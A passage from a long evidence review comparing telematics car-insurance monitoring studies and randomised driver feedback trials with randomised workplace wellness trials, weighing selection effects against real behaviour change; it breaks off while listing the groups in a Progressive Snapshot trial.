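### Reasons to doubt the 30%

The study measures the behaviour effect by how much finishers' claims rose after the device came out. That would overstate the effect if finishers, tired of being careful, drove worse for a while than they ever had before. The researchers couldn't check this directly, because they had customers' past accidents and speeding violations but not their claims history before they joined the insurer. But a temporary lapse should fade, so finishers' claims would then have fallen relative to everyone else's in the following periods. The placebo tests found no such fall.

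The tests also found no gradual rise in claims after monitoring ended, which would be expected if good habits had worn off slowly. The device's effect seems to have ended within the first unmonitored period. This suggests that drivers were responding to the device or the discount rather than learning a skill, although six-month periods are too long to show week-to-week changes.

The 27% of starters who dropped out could also bias the estimate. Their claims were only 4% below those of people who never joined, which supports counting them as unmonitored. When the researchers included everyone who had started, the estimated effect of monitoring was larger. But the researchers note that if people quit because they found they couldn't drive differently, the finishers are those who could, and the estimate is too high for everyone who tries the device.

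Claims may also be a poor measure of crashes. Many crashes never reach an insurer, so a change in claims may partly reflect how often people use their insurance. In a 2023 paper, Jin criticises studies that rely on claims data, including the study with Vasserman. Jin and Vasserman counted only liability claims to reduce this problem, but Jin now doubts that this is enough. For example, a driver hoping for a discount might pay cash for a small dent in someone else's door. The insurer didn't use monitoring data in handling claims, but a nervous customer might not have believed that. This seems unlikely to explain the whole 23%, though it could explain some of it.

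The programme always combined observation, feedback and payment, and Jin and Vasserman treat the whole change in driving as a response to the money. The discount wasn't trivial, at roughly $44 every six months for a customer paying the average premium.

Jin's later work suggests that money matters less than it seemed. The ride company's drivers didn't use their phones any less when changes in state rules reduced their insurance cover, and they used them about as much in the rain, when doing so is more dangerous. But when the company sent a single text message to a random selection of heavy phone users, their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still 15% lower a month later. The message also warned that passengers' complaints could lead to suspension. Phone use fell substantially even when there was no passenger to complain, so Jin concludes that the message worked largely by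 drawing attention to the habit. These were working drivers whose phones already recorded them, so private motorists may respond differently.

Jin and Vasserman expect the effect they estimated for volunteers to be larger than the average for all drivers, because people who refuse monitoring may be less able to change. Today's participants may also differ from those in the study, since monitored policies have grown from less than 4% of the US market in 2014 to a fifth or more now. The effect could be smaller if the programmes have since reached people less interested in proving how well they drive. It could also be larger, since the study's volunteers were already safer than average and had less room to improve.

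Jin and Vasserman's main results were the same in the June 2019 and July 2021 versions of their paper. According to Jin's September 2022 CV, the *Journal of Political Economy* had asked for a revision. In January 2026, EconPapers still listed it only as a working paper.

### Which habits changed

Claims records show how often people crash but not what they do differently. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017; final version in *Marketing Science*, 2019) uses daily sensor records. The study covers more than 100,000 new customers who asked a major US insurer for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014. Customers who joined the insurer's monitoring programme had a device in the car for six months. It alerted them immediately when they braked hard, and a weekly email described their driving. The insurer never charged them more for taking part,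 and their discount, 12% on average, was permanent.

The researchers compared each driver's behaviour with that same driver's behaviour earlier in the programme. After six months the average participant braked hard 21% less often per day, and overall driving scores had also improved. Mileage didn't change. Earlier researchers had expected people to drive about 10% less if their insurance was priced purely by the mile, but under that pricing every extra mile costs the driver money. In this programme mileage was one part of a score, and drivers could brake earlier much more easily than they could give up the drive to work.

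If mileage held steady in Jin and Vasserman's programme, as it did in Soleymanian and colleagues' data, then its drivers had fewer claims because they drove more carefully, not because they drove less. But Soleymanian and colleagues couldn't see how far anyone drove before joining, so their data would show no change for a customer who dropped a few trips in the first week and kept to that.

Young drivers joined more often than older ones and improved faster, and women improved more than men. To find out whether money mattered, the researchers compared states. Some US states have no-fault insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Premiums are usually higher there, so a percentage discount is worth more dollars, while the beeps and emails are the same everywhere. Drivers in the no-fault states improved more, which suggests that feedback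 wasn't the only cause. But the states could also differ in traffic, weather or the kind of people who join, which would make the comparison less reliable.

The bigger weakness is that the researchers had no sensor data on customers who stayed out of the programme, because those customers had no device. They could see that participants improved but not whether other new customers did too, which is quite possible. At Jin and Vasserman's insurer, a third of new customers had no previous insurance, a group that includes new drivers, and another fifth had rewritten an existing policy, usually because they had moved to another state. People in their first months of driving, or on unfamiliar roads, probably brake hard less often over time with or without a device. Young drivers improved fastest, as would be expected from ordinary practice.

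Jin and Vasserman's design deals with this problem, because their unmonitored customers were also new to the insurer. The 21% in Soleymanian and colleagues' study includes any such improvement but, like Aviva's figures, leaves out any change that came as soon as the device was installed.

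## Workplace wellness: what the randomised trials found

Jin and Vasserman had to infer the joiners' normal claim rate from what happened after the device came off. Researchers studying wellness programmes have had a better comparison, because two large US employers let them assign the programme at random. They randomised individual employees at the University of Illinois and whole stores at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores in the eastern US.

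### The Illinois trial

In July 2016 Jones and colleagues invited 12,459 university employees to fill in a 15-minute online survey for a $30 gift card. They randomly chose 3,300 of the 4,834 who finished it, offered them a wellness programme called iThrive with paid time off to take part, and did not let the other 1,534 join.

The researchers also randomised the rewards. In the first year, an employee could earn $0, $100 or $200 for completing the health screening and questionnaire, and either $25 or $75 for each of two terms in which they finished an activity. The maximum total therefore ranged from $50 to $350. Each further increase in the reward raised participation by a smaller amount, which is one reason the researchers paid less in the second year.

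Besides surveys, the researchers had insurance claims for the two thirds of employees who were enrolled in the university's most popular health plan. They also had records of sick leave, pay and departures, swipe-card entries to the campus gym, and the published results of a local running event. These records matter because an employee who wants to please the organisers can exaggerate in a survey but not in an insurance claim.

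### Who took part

Among employees offered the programme, the 56% who later completed the screening and questionnaire had spent an average of $115 a month less on medical care in the 13 months before it began than those who did not. That is $1,384 a year, about a quarter of average spending. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 8% after correcting for the number of spending measures the researchers compared.

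The programme mostly drew people who already saw a doctor now and then, not simply the healthiest. Participants were about 5 percentage points more likely than non-participants to have had some medical spending, but less likely to have spent more than $2,338 a month. A few non-participants with very high spending account for much of the difference in average spending between the groups.

Participants also had healthier habits to begin with. They were 9 percentage points more likely to have run in the local event in the previous three years, against an average of 12%, and they went to the campus gym more often. They were 7 percentage points less likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff. But they had taken slightly more sick leave and were less likely to work over 50 hours a week, so the programme would not have helped an employer select hard workers.

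Some sorting happened before the lottery. Employees who didn't answer the first survey had medical costs of $579 a month, against roughly $480 for those who did. The trial, like Jin and Vasserman's study, is therefore about people who volunteered, although this doesn't bias the comparison between the two randomised groups.

### What the offer changed

After a year, the researchers found no significant difference between employees offered the programme and the control group in 40 of 42 outcomes, including medical spending, sick leave, promotions, gym visits and self-reported health. Average medical spending was $11 a month higher among employees offered the programme, a difference well within the range of chance.

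The two exceptions were screening and employees' view of management. Employees offered the programme were nearly 4 percentage points more likely to say that they had ever had a health screening. The increase was small partly because nearly nine in ten had already had one before the trial. They were also 6 percentage points more likely to believe that management made health and safety a priority, but this difference faded in the second year.

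After 30 months, spending, sick leave, promotions and departures still did not differ significantly between the treatment and control groups. The researchers had also invited the control group to follow-up screenings at 12 and 24 months, so the later results would understate the programme's benefit if screening alone improved people's health. But the control group never got the questionnaire or the classes, and the programme had also shown little effect in the first year, before the control group had any screenings.

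Reif, Chan and colleagues reported the clinical results in a separate paper, *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health* (2020). After two years, they found no significant effect on weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, on diagnoses of diabetes or high blood pressure, or on visits to doctors and hospitals. The blood pressure estimate is precise enough to exclude an average fall of more than 1.5 points, from a level of about 122. It is based on the 36% of subjects who came to the final screening, but that share was the same in both groups, and the people screened from each group had looked similar at the start.

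The programme did change some of what people reported. At two years, 92% of employees offered the programme said they had a regular doctor, against 86% of the control group. They also rated their own chances of obesity, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and high blood sugar slightly lower, although their measurements were the same as the control group's. Reif and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a sign that employees expected the programme to improve their health. Normal results at the first screening might also have reassured some employees.

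### The same data, analysed two ways

Jones and colleagues then analysed their data as if they had not assigned the offer at random. Among employees who received the offer, they compared those who completed the screening and questionnaire with those who didn't. They set this comparison beside the randomised estimate of the effect on participants, which is the effect of the offer scaled up to account for employees who didn't take it up. The figures in brackets are adjusted for factors such as earlier health, earlier spending, age and pay.

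| First-year outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Randomised estimate for participants |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower ($104 lower) | $18 higher ($52 higher) |
| Left the job | 8.0 points less likely (6.3 less) | 2.2 points less likely (2.3 less) |
| Days at the campus gym per year | 3.5 more (2.2 more) | 0.1 fewer (0.8 more) |
| Ran in the local event | 5.9 points more likely (2.4 more) | 0.3 points more likely (1.1 less) |

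None of the randomised estimates in the table is distinguishable from zero, and those for spending suggest a small extra cost. An employer who saw only the first column would conclude that the programme saved over $1,600 a year per participant and kept staff from leaving.

Both the randomised comparison and the comparison of participants with non-participants link the programme to fewer departures, but the effect in the randomised comparison is about a third as large and had disappeared by 30 months. People who already plan to leave probably don't bother to book a blood test at work, so participants would be less likely to leave even if the programme had no effect.

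Adjusting for earlier health and spending removed only about a quarter of the apparent saving, even though Jones and colleagues had far more information than most employers would. They emphasise that the adjusted saving of $104 lies outside the 99% confidence interval of the randomised estimate, but it is only just outside. The interval runs from a saving of about $101 to an extra cost of about $205, and the $104 is itself uncertain by about $62 either way. The gap before the programme started is better evidence of sorting. Participants' spending was already $115 a month lower than non-participants' then, which iThrive could not have caused.

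The earlier gap can also be used to check Jin and Vasserman's method. The difference between participants and non-participants grew from $115 a month before the programme to $137 during it, so a simple difference-in-differences gives a saving of about $22 a month. That is much closer to the randomised result than the plain comparison is, and well within the randomised result's margin of error. This is one case, which measures a different outcome from theirs and uses the period before the programme, rather than after it, for comparison. But it gives some reason to trust the method when a lottery is impossible.

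### The trial at BJ's Wholesale Club

Song and Baicker reported the first 18 months of the BJ's trial in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019). They randomly chose 20 of 160 stores for the programme. Those stores had about 4,000 employees, and the 140 comparison stores had about 29,000. Because they randomised whole stores, colleagues in the same store could influence each other without biasing the comparison.

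The programme had eight modules on topics such as nutrition, exercise and stress. According to the trial's analysis plan, *The Impact of Workplace Wellness on Health Care Spending* (Song and Baicker, 2020), each module ran for four to ten weeks, and participants received $25 to $50 for completing one. A dietitian spent about eight hours a week at each store, running activities such as cooking demonstrations and group exercise.

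The researchers measured 80 outcomes after 18 months, and two improved significantly. In the programme stores, 70% of staff who answered the survey said they exercised regularly, against 62% in the comparison stores, and 69% said they were actively managing their weight, against 55%. The programme had no significant effect on the other 27 survey measures, the 10 clinical measures (including body mass index), the 38 measures of medical spending and use, or the three job measures (absence, length of employment and performance).

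More people said they were managing their weight, but weight didn't change measurably. People may have begun to try and not yet succeeded, or the programme may have taught them which answers sound good. In *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*, J-PAL suggests a third explanation, that running the programme across a whole store may have changed the workplace culture. That would help explain why these survey answers improved at BJ's and not in Illinois.

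Over three years, 28% of employees at the programme stores completed at least one module, according to MedCity News, *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement*. If only those employees had changed, the share of them managing their weight would have had to rise by about 49 points to produce the 14-point overall increase. But only 45% of staff in the comparison stores weren't already managing their weight. People who answered the survey had probably joined more often than others, which would make the required rise smaller. Still, it seems likely that some of the overall increase came from colleagues' influence or from people describing the same habits differently.

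For the second phase, the researchers added five stores to each of the two groups that took surveys and screenings, and the vendor ran four more modules. The three-year results, published in June 2021, were much the same. The share of employees who said they were actively managing their weight was about 11% higher at stores with the programme, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. The researchers found no significant differences in clinical measures, medical spending, absence, length of employment or job performance.

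### The savings that earlier studies promised

Baicker and Song had themselves helped to raise expectations. Their 2010 meta-analysis with the economist David Cutler, *Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings*, estimated that medical costs fell by $3.27 and absence costs by $2.73 for every dollar an employer spent on wellness.

Jones and colleagues compared these figures with the results of their own trial. In its first year, iThrive cost $152 per employee offered it. At the most favourable end of the 99% confidence intervals, it saved $2.61 in medical costs and $0.60 in absence costs per dollar spent, so the intervals exclude both of the 2010 averages. Of 112 estimates they collected from earlier studies, 94 lay outside the trial's 95% confidence intervals.

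Most earlier studies compared participants with non-participants, so selection probably explains many of the savings they found, but it can't explain all of them. When Jones and colleagues looked only at earlier randomised trials, 21 of 22 estimates still lay outside the intervals from their own study. Another likely cause is publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour striking results. Among the 40 studies detailed enough to test for it, a statistically insignificant result appeared about a third as likely to be published as a significant saving. Once the researchers corrected for this, the average saving was no longer distinguishable from zero.

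The Illinois trial still leaves open the possibility that wellness programmes pay for themselves. Its best estimate is a small increase in medical spending, but the 95% interval extends to a saving of $21 a month, or $252 a year, which is more than the $152 cost. *Health Affairs Kills Wellness Dead* (2021), a post on the critic's blog They Said What?, treats the three-year BJ's results as proof that such programmes have no impact at all. That goes further than the evidence, because both trials could have missed a modest benefit.

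### Could sorting alone pay for the programme?

Jones and colleagues also worked out how many extra low-cost workers iThrive would have to attract or keep to pay for itself without improving anyone's health.

About 39% of eligible staff joined the study and 56% of those offered the programme took part, so about 22% of the workforce would participate if the university offered it to everyone in the study. At $271 per participant, that is $59 per eligible employee. During the first year, participants cost about $1,660 less in medical care than non-participants. After the $271 programme cost, each additional worker of the kind who participates would save the university $1,387 a year. The university would therefore break even if the share of such workers rose by 4.3 percentage points (59 ÷ 1,387).

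The trial tested this among staff the university already employed. About 20% of subjects left over 30 months, and the wellness offer had almost no effect on that share. The 95% interval excludes an improvement in retention of more than 2.4 points. Even if every extra person who stayed had been a low spender, an improvement of that size would fall well short of 4.3 points. Song and Baicker likewise found no change in length of employment at BJ's.

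Average retention could be unchanged even if the programme persuaded some healthy people to stay and an equal number of unhealthy people to leave. But iThrive gave people who refused to take part little reason to leave, because they lost only the chance of a reward. An employer that charges people more for health insurance if they refuse might see a different result.

Neither trial could test whether the programmes affected recruitment, because all the Illinois subjects already worked for the university and the BJ's researchers didn't study job applicants. Song and Baicker wrote in the Washington Post that wellness programmes may be worthwhile for employers who want to attract workers who value such programmes. Employers could still profit from sorting, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it is for car insurers. An insurer can offer its safest drivers a better price, but most employers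 pay everyone the same reward for a screening, which gives their healthiest staff no particular reason to stay.

Sorting can still move money between employees. If an employer discounts insurance premiums for participants and recovers the cost from everybody else, the Illinois figures suggest that the lowest earners and those with high medical bills would be more likely to pay.

### Too short, too weak or aimed at the wrong people

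An editorial published with the first BJ's results argued that such broad programmes may lack the "intensity, duration, and focus on particular employee segments" needed to produce quick results (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2019). Song also raised the question of time (Harvard Gazette, *Workplace wellness programs yield unimpressive results in short term*, 2019).

Effects had not emerged by 30 months in Illinois or by three years at BJ's. Preventing a heart attack can take decades, so large savings on hospital care are unlikely this soon. But blood pressure or exercise ought to change before a programme prevents heart attacks, and neither showed a lasting change outside the surveys. Reif, Jones and Molitor said in 2020 that they were still collecting data on longer-run effects.

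Low participation is a fair criticism of the BJ's programme, where employees completed an average of 1.3 of the first eight modules. It applies less to Illinois, where 27% of employees with an offer finished an activity in the first autumn. Most firms in an employer survey that Jones and colleagues cite had activity participation below 20%, so the Illinois programme was, if anything, more popular than usual. But the trial's estimate for participants covers everyone who completed the screening and questionnaire, and half of them never finished an autumn activity. It can't show the effect of attending every weekly exercise session for a year.

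Larger rewards might help. Einav, Lee and Levin (2017), in *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Health and Healthcare*, studied a large US employer that tied substantial payments to employees' health. Around 80% of eligible staff took part, and their health improved over four years. This suggests that wellness programmes can work, and paying for better health is closer to a driver's discount than paying $100 for attendance is. However, the study analysed an existing programme without random assignment, so regression to the mean may explain some of the improvement. US law also limits such payments.

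There is a stronger medical case for targeting people who are already ill. SHRM points to DiRECT, a British trial in which nurses and dietitians put people with early type 2 diabetes on a strict diet through their doctors' practices. Of 143 participants, 53 were in remission after two years. DiRECT provided intensive treatment for a diagnosed disease, however, and the people such treatment would help most may skip a voluntary screening at work. Jones and colleagues suggest that their absence could explain why workplace programmes disappointed.

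After the clinical results from Illinois appeared, three critics noted that programmes differ widely and cited a study linking participation to better heart health. In their reply, *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs*, Reif, Jones and Molitor (2020) agreed that another programme could produce different results. But they objected to the study as evidence, because comparing volunteers with refusers would have given the wrong answer about iThrive too.

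Two of those critics, Norsen and Singh, later worked on a study of savings at the University of Rochester. *The Financial Impact of an Employee Wellness Program* (Boyce, DeVoe and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier finding that nearly half of enrolled employees at moderate or high risk of heart disease did better than predicted. But if the predictions were accurate, about half would do better than predicted even without a programme.

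### Newer studies

Recent publications do little to change these conclusions because many use the designs that the two trials called into question. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* reports that healthcare workers in the United Arab Emirates lost weight and got fitter over a 90-day programme. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers call for randomised trials. *Benefits of an Innovative 90-Day Longevity Workplace Program on Health* also reports weight loss in a second programme there, but the drop-out rate was high, so people who made no progress may be missing from the results.

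Reviews still place such findings beside the trials. *A review of the business case for workforce nutrition initiatives* includes both Song and Baicker's null result and a US manufacturer where participants' health claims fell by 48% in a year while non-participants' stayed the same. Claims could easily fall that much without any effect from the programme if people joined after an expensive year of illness. *Occupational health interventions’ impact on absenteeism and economic returns*, a systematic review, covers programmes as different as the one in the BJ's trial and daily six-minute breaks at an Australian hospital, so an average across its studies would not describe any particular programme.

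A randomised trial in a Dutch meat processing company supports the American results. The 305 workers in the trial were offered regular health checks, with different groups starting at different times. According to *Effectiveness and Cost-benefit Evaluation of a Comprehensive Workers’ Health Surveillance Program*, sickness absence, ability to work and productivity were all better before the checks began than after. The design couldn't fully separate the programme's effects from other changes late in the trial, so the results don't establish that health checks harm people, but they show no sign of a benefit.

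### Why a yearly screening may differ from a driving score

Jin and Vasserman attributed about two thirds of the gap in car insurance claims to changed behaviour, whereas in Illinois sorting appears to account for nearly all of the gap in medical spending. The difference may be partly due to the methods, because the insurance estimate isn't based on random assignment. Monitoring may also work better in a car for practical reasons.

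A telematics device records the behaviour itself. If a driver brakes hard, the device beeps within moments, and the driver knows why. A cholesterol reading reflects months of meals, as well as age, genes and medication. Illinois employees got their score card some days after the screening and then waited a year for the next one. Nobody monitored what they ate in between, so any effect of being observed would have been confined to the few weeks before the appointment, at most.

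Driving habits are also easier to change than health habits. Leaving more room in front delays a driver by a few seconds, but regular exercise takes hours every week and quitting smoking means overcoming an addiction. Soleymanian and colleagues saw a similar difference among driving habits, where people braked hard less often but didn't drive fewer miles.

A driver also has to drive well to earn a good discount, while an employee who has a blood test and changes nothing still gets the full reward. A driver who slows down is immediately less likely to crash, so a study can detect the effect within months, while better eating may take years to reduce medical bills.

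The BJ's trial included a little continuous monitoring. In its third year, employees in a team challenge counted their steps with a fitness device and could log them from January to July 2017. Screenings between August and October showed no clinical improvement. But the challenge was one of twelve modules in a programme that most employees never joined, so it is a weak test of the effect of daily feedback.

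## Randomised trials of feedback and payment for drivers

Ebert and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built an imitation of a usage-based insurance programme and chose at random which drivers got its feedback and payments. The studies of insurance customers by Jin and Vasserman and by Soleymanian and colleagues had no such random assignment. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motoring clubs, commissioned the trial.

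### The Pennsylvania trial

Between January and March 2024 the researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram, offering American smartphone owners who commuted regularly $150 to join a driving study. Volunteers installed an app that scores driving with the same algorithms as many insurers' apps but gives no feedback of its own. After six weeks of recording, the researchers randomly divided 1,449 people who had logged at least 24 trips as drivers into four groups.

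For the next twelve weeks, the app kept recording the 372 drivers in the control group but gave them no feedback. Drivers in the other groups got a text message with their scores every Sunday, a safety tip every Monday and a link to a page with more detail. They could also earn up to $100 at the end, depending on their overall safety score out of 100, the average of separate scores for phone use, speed, braking and acceleration. One group got weekly feedback on all four behaviours, much as an insurance customer does. In another, an algorithm picked each driver's lowest-scoring behaviour and set a target for it, usually five points higher. Drivers in the last group chose which behaviour to work on and set their own target.

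The advertisement left out the extra $100, so that drivers who landed in the control group wouldn't quit in disappointment. Hardly anyone in any group did quit, and about 95% of participants answered the final survey. Drop-out, which could have produced much of the improvement in Aviva's figures, can't explain these results:

| Average over the twelve weeks | Observed only | Standard feedback | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
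|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 76.2 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Compared with the control group, drivers who got feedback and a chance of payment sped 11–13% less, braked hard 16–21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16–25% less often. These differences are each unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. Speeding, defined as driving at least 10 miles per hour over the limit, fell by about a quarter of a minute per hour. The safety score improved by about three points, a little over a quarter of the standard deviation between drivers at the start.

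The researchers had expected drivers to improve more if they worked on one behaviour at a time. The assigned-goal group did slightly better than the standard group, but the difference was no longer close to significant once the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. The groups may have behaved more alike than intended, since all drivers could see all four scores on the detailed page. In the first week, drivers with standard feedback tried to improve 1.7 behaviours on average, compared with 1.6 for those with an assigned goal and 1.4 for those who chose one.

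Ebert, McDonald and colleagues have since published the trial in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* as *A national randomized field experiment testing the impact of simulated usage-based insurance*.

### What the observed-only group shows

Drivers in all four groups, including the control group, knew that the app was recording them, so any caution this caused should have affected the groups alike. Subtracting the control group's result removes that caution, along with the effects of season and practice, and leaves the effect of the messages and the money.

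The trial can't show how much people's driving changed when the recording began, because the same app recorded the six baseline weeks. In an invented example, drivers brake hard 11 times per 100 miles when nobody records them, 10 times when an app does, and 8 times when the app also gives them weekly feedback. The trial would measure the fall from 10 to 8 but not the fall from 11 to 10. A driver who joined an insurer's programme would go from 11 to 8. Jin and Vasserman's estimate, which compares claims with and without the device, includes the effect of being recorded.

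The control group's record may show such an effect. Its hard braking rose from 8.8 times per 100 miles in the baseline weeks to 9.7 afterwards, and its rapid accelerations rose from 10.6 to 11.5. Drivers may have driven more carefully at first and then forgotten about the app. But the baseline ran from winter into spring and the following twelve weeks from spring into summer, so traffic or weather could also explain the increases. The group's overall safety score also didn't change.

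Drivers who got feedback braked hard only 7–9% less often than in their own baseline weeks, so about half of the trial's effect on braking came from avoiding this rise, whatever its cause. A before-and-after study like that of Soleymanian and colleagues would have missed that half.

In the final survey, more than three quarters of drivers in the groups with feedback agreed that the programme had helped them to be safer drivers. In the control group, 53% agreed, although they had received no feedback, tips or reward for driving well. Some of them may have agreed out of politeness to the people paying them. Others may have become more careful in the first days of recording, which the trial could not detect because it had no earlier data on their driving.

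Drivers who opened the detailed page more often improved more, but how often they opened it was not randomised, so selection could explain the difference. Ebert and colleagues cite an industry study in which driving improved only among insurance customers who used their app regularly, and selection could explain that result too.

### Why phone use didn't change

At the start of the trial, drivers handled their phones for about 6% of their driving time and scored an average of 92.5 out of 100 for phone use. They spent only about 4% of the time speeding but scored 71 for it. The researchers had used the scoring company's formula unchanged, and it penalised phone use far less than speeding. In Penn Medicine's account of the trial, Ebert says that the average driver in effect got an "A" for phone use but deserved a "C".

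Because the algorithm assigned each driver the goal of improving their lowest score, only 4% of the assigned-goal group started with phone use. In the feedback groups, about a quarter of drivers said they had tried to improve their phone use in the first week, compared with nearly half each for braking and acceleration. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it by giving some drivers a harsher phone score. Phone use may also be harder to give up than late braking, because people enjoy it or expect an urgent message.

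### What happened when the messages stopped

The app kept recording for six more weeks after the messages and the rewards for good driving stopped. All three groups that had received feedback kept their higher safety scores, at 78.9 to 79.4 against 76.2 for the control group, and continued to spend less time speeding.

Only the assigned-goal group still had significantly lower rates of hard braking and rapid acceleration than the control group. The standard group's difference probably lost significance more because the period was shorter than because drivers returned to old habits. Its drivers braked hard 7.5 times per 100 miles, against 9.2 in the control group, a gap that was almost as large as before and narrowly missed significance. The chosen-goal group, however, seems to have lost some of its improvement. Its overall risk, a combined measure of how often the four behaviours occurred,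 was no longer clearly different from the control group's.

During these weeks drivers still had the app on their phones and got $5 for each week it worked. The results therefore show that the improvement outlasted the feedback and the reward, at least for a while, but not that it would outlast the recording. In Jin and Vasserman's study, claims rose once the device was removed.

The volunteers also differed from insurance customers. About 90% had at least some college education, compared with 59% of the customers in an earlier study by the same group. Their score covered only four behaviours, which the researchers picked because people can presumably change them. They also got a weekly text, which not every insurer sends.

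### Trials that separate feedback from payment

In the Pennsylvania trial, every driver who got feedback could also receive a payment, so the trial can't show which of the two made the difference. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues tested feedback and payment separately and together on customers in Progressive's Snapshot programme (*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, 2024). In Australia, Stevenson, Harris and colleagues compared feedback alone with feedback plus money that drivers lost if they drove riskily (*The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour*, 2021).

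Other researchers have tested giving drivers feedback without paying them for good driving. The State Insurance Regulatory Authority's *NSW Young Drivers Telematics Trial* (2019) describes a government trial in New South Wales of an app combined with an in-car warning light. In *Nudging Drivers to Safety*, Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues (2019) sent short messages to people in India who had installed a driving app. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the newest trial, reported in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, among Ohio teenagers who had received a traffic ticket.

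| Trial | Drivers and duration | What drivers got | Result compared with the control group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebert and colleagues | 1,449 US volunteers, 12 weeks plus 6 of follow-up | Weekly feedback and up to $100 | Speeding 11–13% lower, hard braking 16–21% lower, phone use unchanged | No group with feedback alone |
| Delgado and colleagues | 2,020 US insurance customers, 7 weeks | Weekly feedback on phone use, payment, or both | Phone use 15–21% lower with both, no clear change with one | Only 12% of invited customers joined |
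| Stevenson and colleagues | 174 Australian drivers, 28 weeks | Weekly feedback, with or without money to lose | Combined score 2.6 points higher with both, no clear change in single behaviours | Too few drivers |
| State Insurance Regulatory Authority | 717 young Australian drivers, about six months | App and in-car light | Speeding by over 20 km/h 39% lower, extreme braking 42% lower | Unusually safety-conscious volunteers |
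| Choudhary and colleagues | 529 Indian app users, 12 weeks | A message every three days about their own scores | Trip score about 4.5 points higher with two types of message, unchanged with a third | Main analysis leaves out half the drivers |
| Yang and colleagues | 240 US teenagers, 3 months plus 3 of follow-up | Alerts and reports, with or without training for a parent | Risky events 32% lower with parent training, unchanged without | No measure of how much families used the reports |

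### Feedback without payment

The trials without payment for good driving show that feedback alone can change driving, but not reliably. The New South Wales drivers who received feedback had 24% fewer harsh turns and 25% fewer very rapid accelerations per 1,000 kilometres than the control group, as well as less speeding and extreme braking. The improvements in braking and cornering lasted through the trial, but those in moderate speeding were smaller and varied over time. Men in their first year of provisional driving improved most. This is encouraging because the young men who crash most are a natural target for such a device, although the men who volunteered were probably not the riskiest.

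In the Indian trial, everyone with the app, including the control group, saw a score after each trip. The researchers randomly chose some drivers to also get a message every three days. The message compared their latest trip with their personal best, their average or their previous trip, and encouraged them to beat that score or keep progressing. The other drivers got a neutral message thanking them for using the app.

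Messages about a driver's best score and messages about their average score each improved the trip score by about 4.5 points out of 100, relative to the control group. Comparing a trip with the previous one had no effect. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that a single trip's score varies too much to be a useful goal. The version of *Nudging Drivers to Safety* published in *Management Science* adds an online experiment, unrelated to driving, in which messages about people's best and average scores made them try harder.

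As in Pennsylvania, about half of the gain came from avoiding a decline. The control group's average score fell by 2.3 points after the experiment began, while the two successful groups' scores rose by 2.2 and 2.7. The control drivers still got a score after every trip, so routine feedback didn't stop them from getting worse. The researchers go further and argue that simple feedback makes people drive worse, partly on the evidence that drivers who had just looked at their scores did about two points worse on the next trip. But nobody randomised when drivers looked, and a driver may check the app before an unusual or difficult journey.

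The main Indian analysis covers only the 529 drivers, out of 1,069, who made trips both before and after the messages began. If the messages influenced who kept using the app, the groups might no longer be comparable. The groups ranged from 109 to 149 drivers, a spread that could be due to chance but is wide enough to be slightly worrying.

These Indian drivers had joined through Facebook and text-message campaigns and weren't driving for a living. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, used a randomised experiment at the ride-hailing company Uber and found that drivers drove better when told about their past driving, especially the worst performers. Uber drivers have to worry about passenger ratings, so their response doesn't show what private motorists would do.

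The Ohio trial is the least encouraging for feedback alone. Yang and colleagues fitted devices to the cars of 16- and 17-year-olds recruited at juvenile traffic courts, and switched off the feedback for the control group. The others heard an alert when they braked or accelerated hard or drove above 75 miles per hour, and every two weeks they got a report comparing their score with other participants' scores. Over six months, the teenagers with feedback had nearly the same rate of risky events as the control group (2% lower, with a margin of error from 26% lower to 31% higher).

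The teenagers who received feedback did speed for a smaller share of the miles on trips where they sped at all. The researchers estimated a 36% reduction, but the simple averages were about half of the miles in the control group and about four tenths with feedback, which suggests a reduction nearer a fifth. Alerts may have prompted the teenagers to slow down once they were speeding without preventing them from starting.

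Teenagers had 32% fewer risky events than the control group when their parents also saw the reports and had a 50-minute training session in how to talk about them. These parents also had a follow-up session and 26 online lessons. Because they got both the reports and the training, it's unclear whether the benefit came from better conversations or from the teenagers knowing that a parent was reading the reports. The second would be an observation effect, but with a parent watching, who has more interest in the teenager's driving than a research team does.

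### What payment adds

The Snapshot trial gives the clearest test of payment. Delgado and colleagues recruited customers who had been in the programme for one to two months, at a time when phone use didn't affect their price. The control group got neither feedback nor a reward for using the phone less. The other five groups got:

- a weekly notification comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers;
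- up to $50 at the end of the seven weeks, with no notification;
- the notification and up to $50 at the end;
- the notification and up to $7.15 a week, which the researchers described as money the driver would lose by using the phone too much;
- the same as the previous group, with the weekly amount doubled.

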